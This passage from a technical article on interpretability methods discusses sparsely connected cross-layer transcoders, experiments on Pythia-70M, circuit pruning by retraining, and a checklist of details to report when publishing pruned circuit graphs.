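Another way to avoid choosing an edge threshold for each graph is to train a dictionary whose features have few connections. In a sparsely connected CLT, every possible connection between two features has a learned on/off switch. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises switches that are on. The switches are the same for every input, so a pair of features is either always connected or never connected.

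This removes the long tail of weak edges before the graph is drawn, but it moves the choice into training, where the size of the penalty determines how many connections remain. It also doesn't identify which active features matter for a particular output, so a large graph may still need its nodes pruned.

An early experiment with this method on Pythia-70M also used SAEs for the attention outputs. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high even when every connection was on. Features took their input from reconstructions of earlier features, without error nodes to correct them, so errors built up from layer to layer. Many features also stopped activating. Ordinary dictionaries trained the same way had a similar problem, so the new design was not the only cause.

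The experiment examined the connections of features from a version in which the median feature had about 100 connections. Many of those connections seemed interpretable, but a reader would have trouble following 100 inputs to one feature. This version also took its attention patterns from the original model, so it didn't explain them.

Memory is also an obstacle, because the number of switches grows with the square of the number of features. Suppose each of the six layers has two dictionaries of 10,000 features. The 12 dictionaries form 66 pairs, and each pair needs 100 million switches, or 6.6 billion in total. That is more than 90 times the number of parameters in Pythia-70M. Storing only a limited list of candidate connections for each feature would reduce the memory needed, but the length of the list would be another setting to choose.

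*Circuit Condensation* (2026) changes the language model instead of the dictionary. It alternates between pruning edges and retraining the model to recover the behaviour, which concentrates the behaviour in a smaller circuit. For circuits with 16 edges or fewer, this gradual procedure retained 0.965 accuracy, while cutting to the same size in one step and then retraining gave 0.026. However, the small circuit describes the retrained model, and the original may have produced the behaviour in a more distributed way.

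### What to report

To reproduce a pruned circuit, a reader needs more than the two thresholds. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues, for example, offers one set of per-layer transcoders and two sets of CLTs for Gemma-2-2B, so the model's name and a share of 0.8 don't identify a graph. A report should state:

- **Model and dictionary:** the exact versions, including the dictionary's type and size.
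- **Inputs and output measure:** the full prompts or dataset, any patch inputs, and the logits or loss that the graph explains.
- **Scores:** how the software estimates effects or calculates influence, including its treatment of negative values, token positions and averages over examples.
- **Pruning:** the node and edge thresholds, any earlier limit on the number of features, which nodes count towards a share, which are exempt, and whether the software rescales the graph or removes stranded nodes.
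- **Size:** the number of nodes and edges before and after pruning, with error nodes counted separately.
- **Evaluation:** the scores on new examples, the ablation method, and whether the test removes edges or only nodes.
- **Choice of threshold:** how the researchers chose it, and what changes at a stricter and a looser setting.
- **Manual changes:** any features that the researchers removed, selected or grouped by hand.

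A circuit's measured accuracy can depend on whether the evaluation keeps whole nodes or only selected edges. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected node, instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Marks and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing nodes but not individual edges, so their test can't show whether their edge threshold is suitable.

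Circuit-tracer stores an annotated circuit, including its selected features and groups, in a web link so that readers can open the same diagram. The scores of the deleted nodes and edges are also useful for seeing how the circuit changes with the threshold. For a fixed effect threshold, the scores of all nodes and edges are enough to rebuild the graph at any threshold. For cumulative influence, the saved data should include the full graph's edge weights and the output tokens' probabilities, because the algorithm recalculates influence after it removes nodes.
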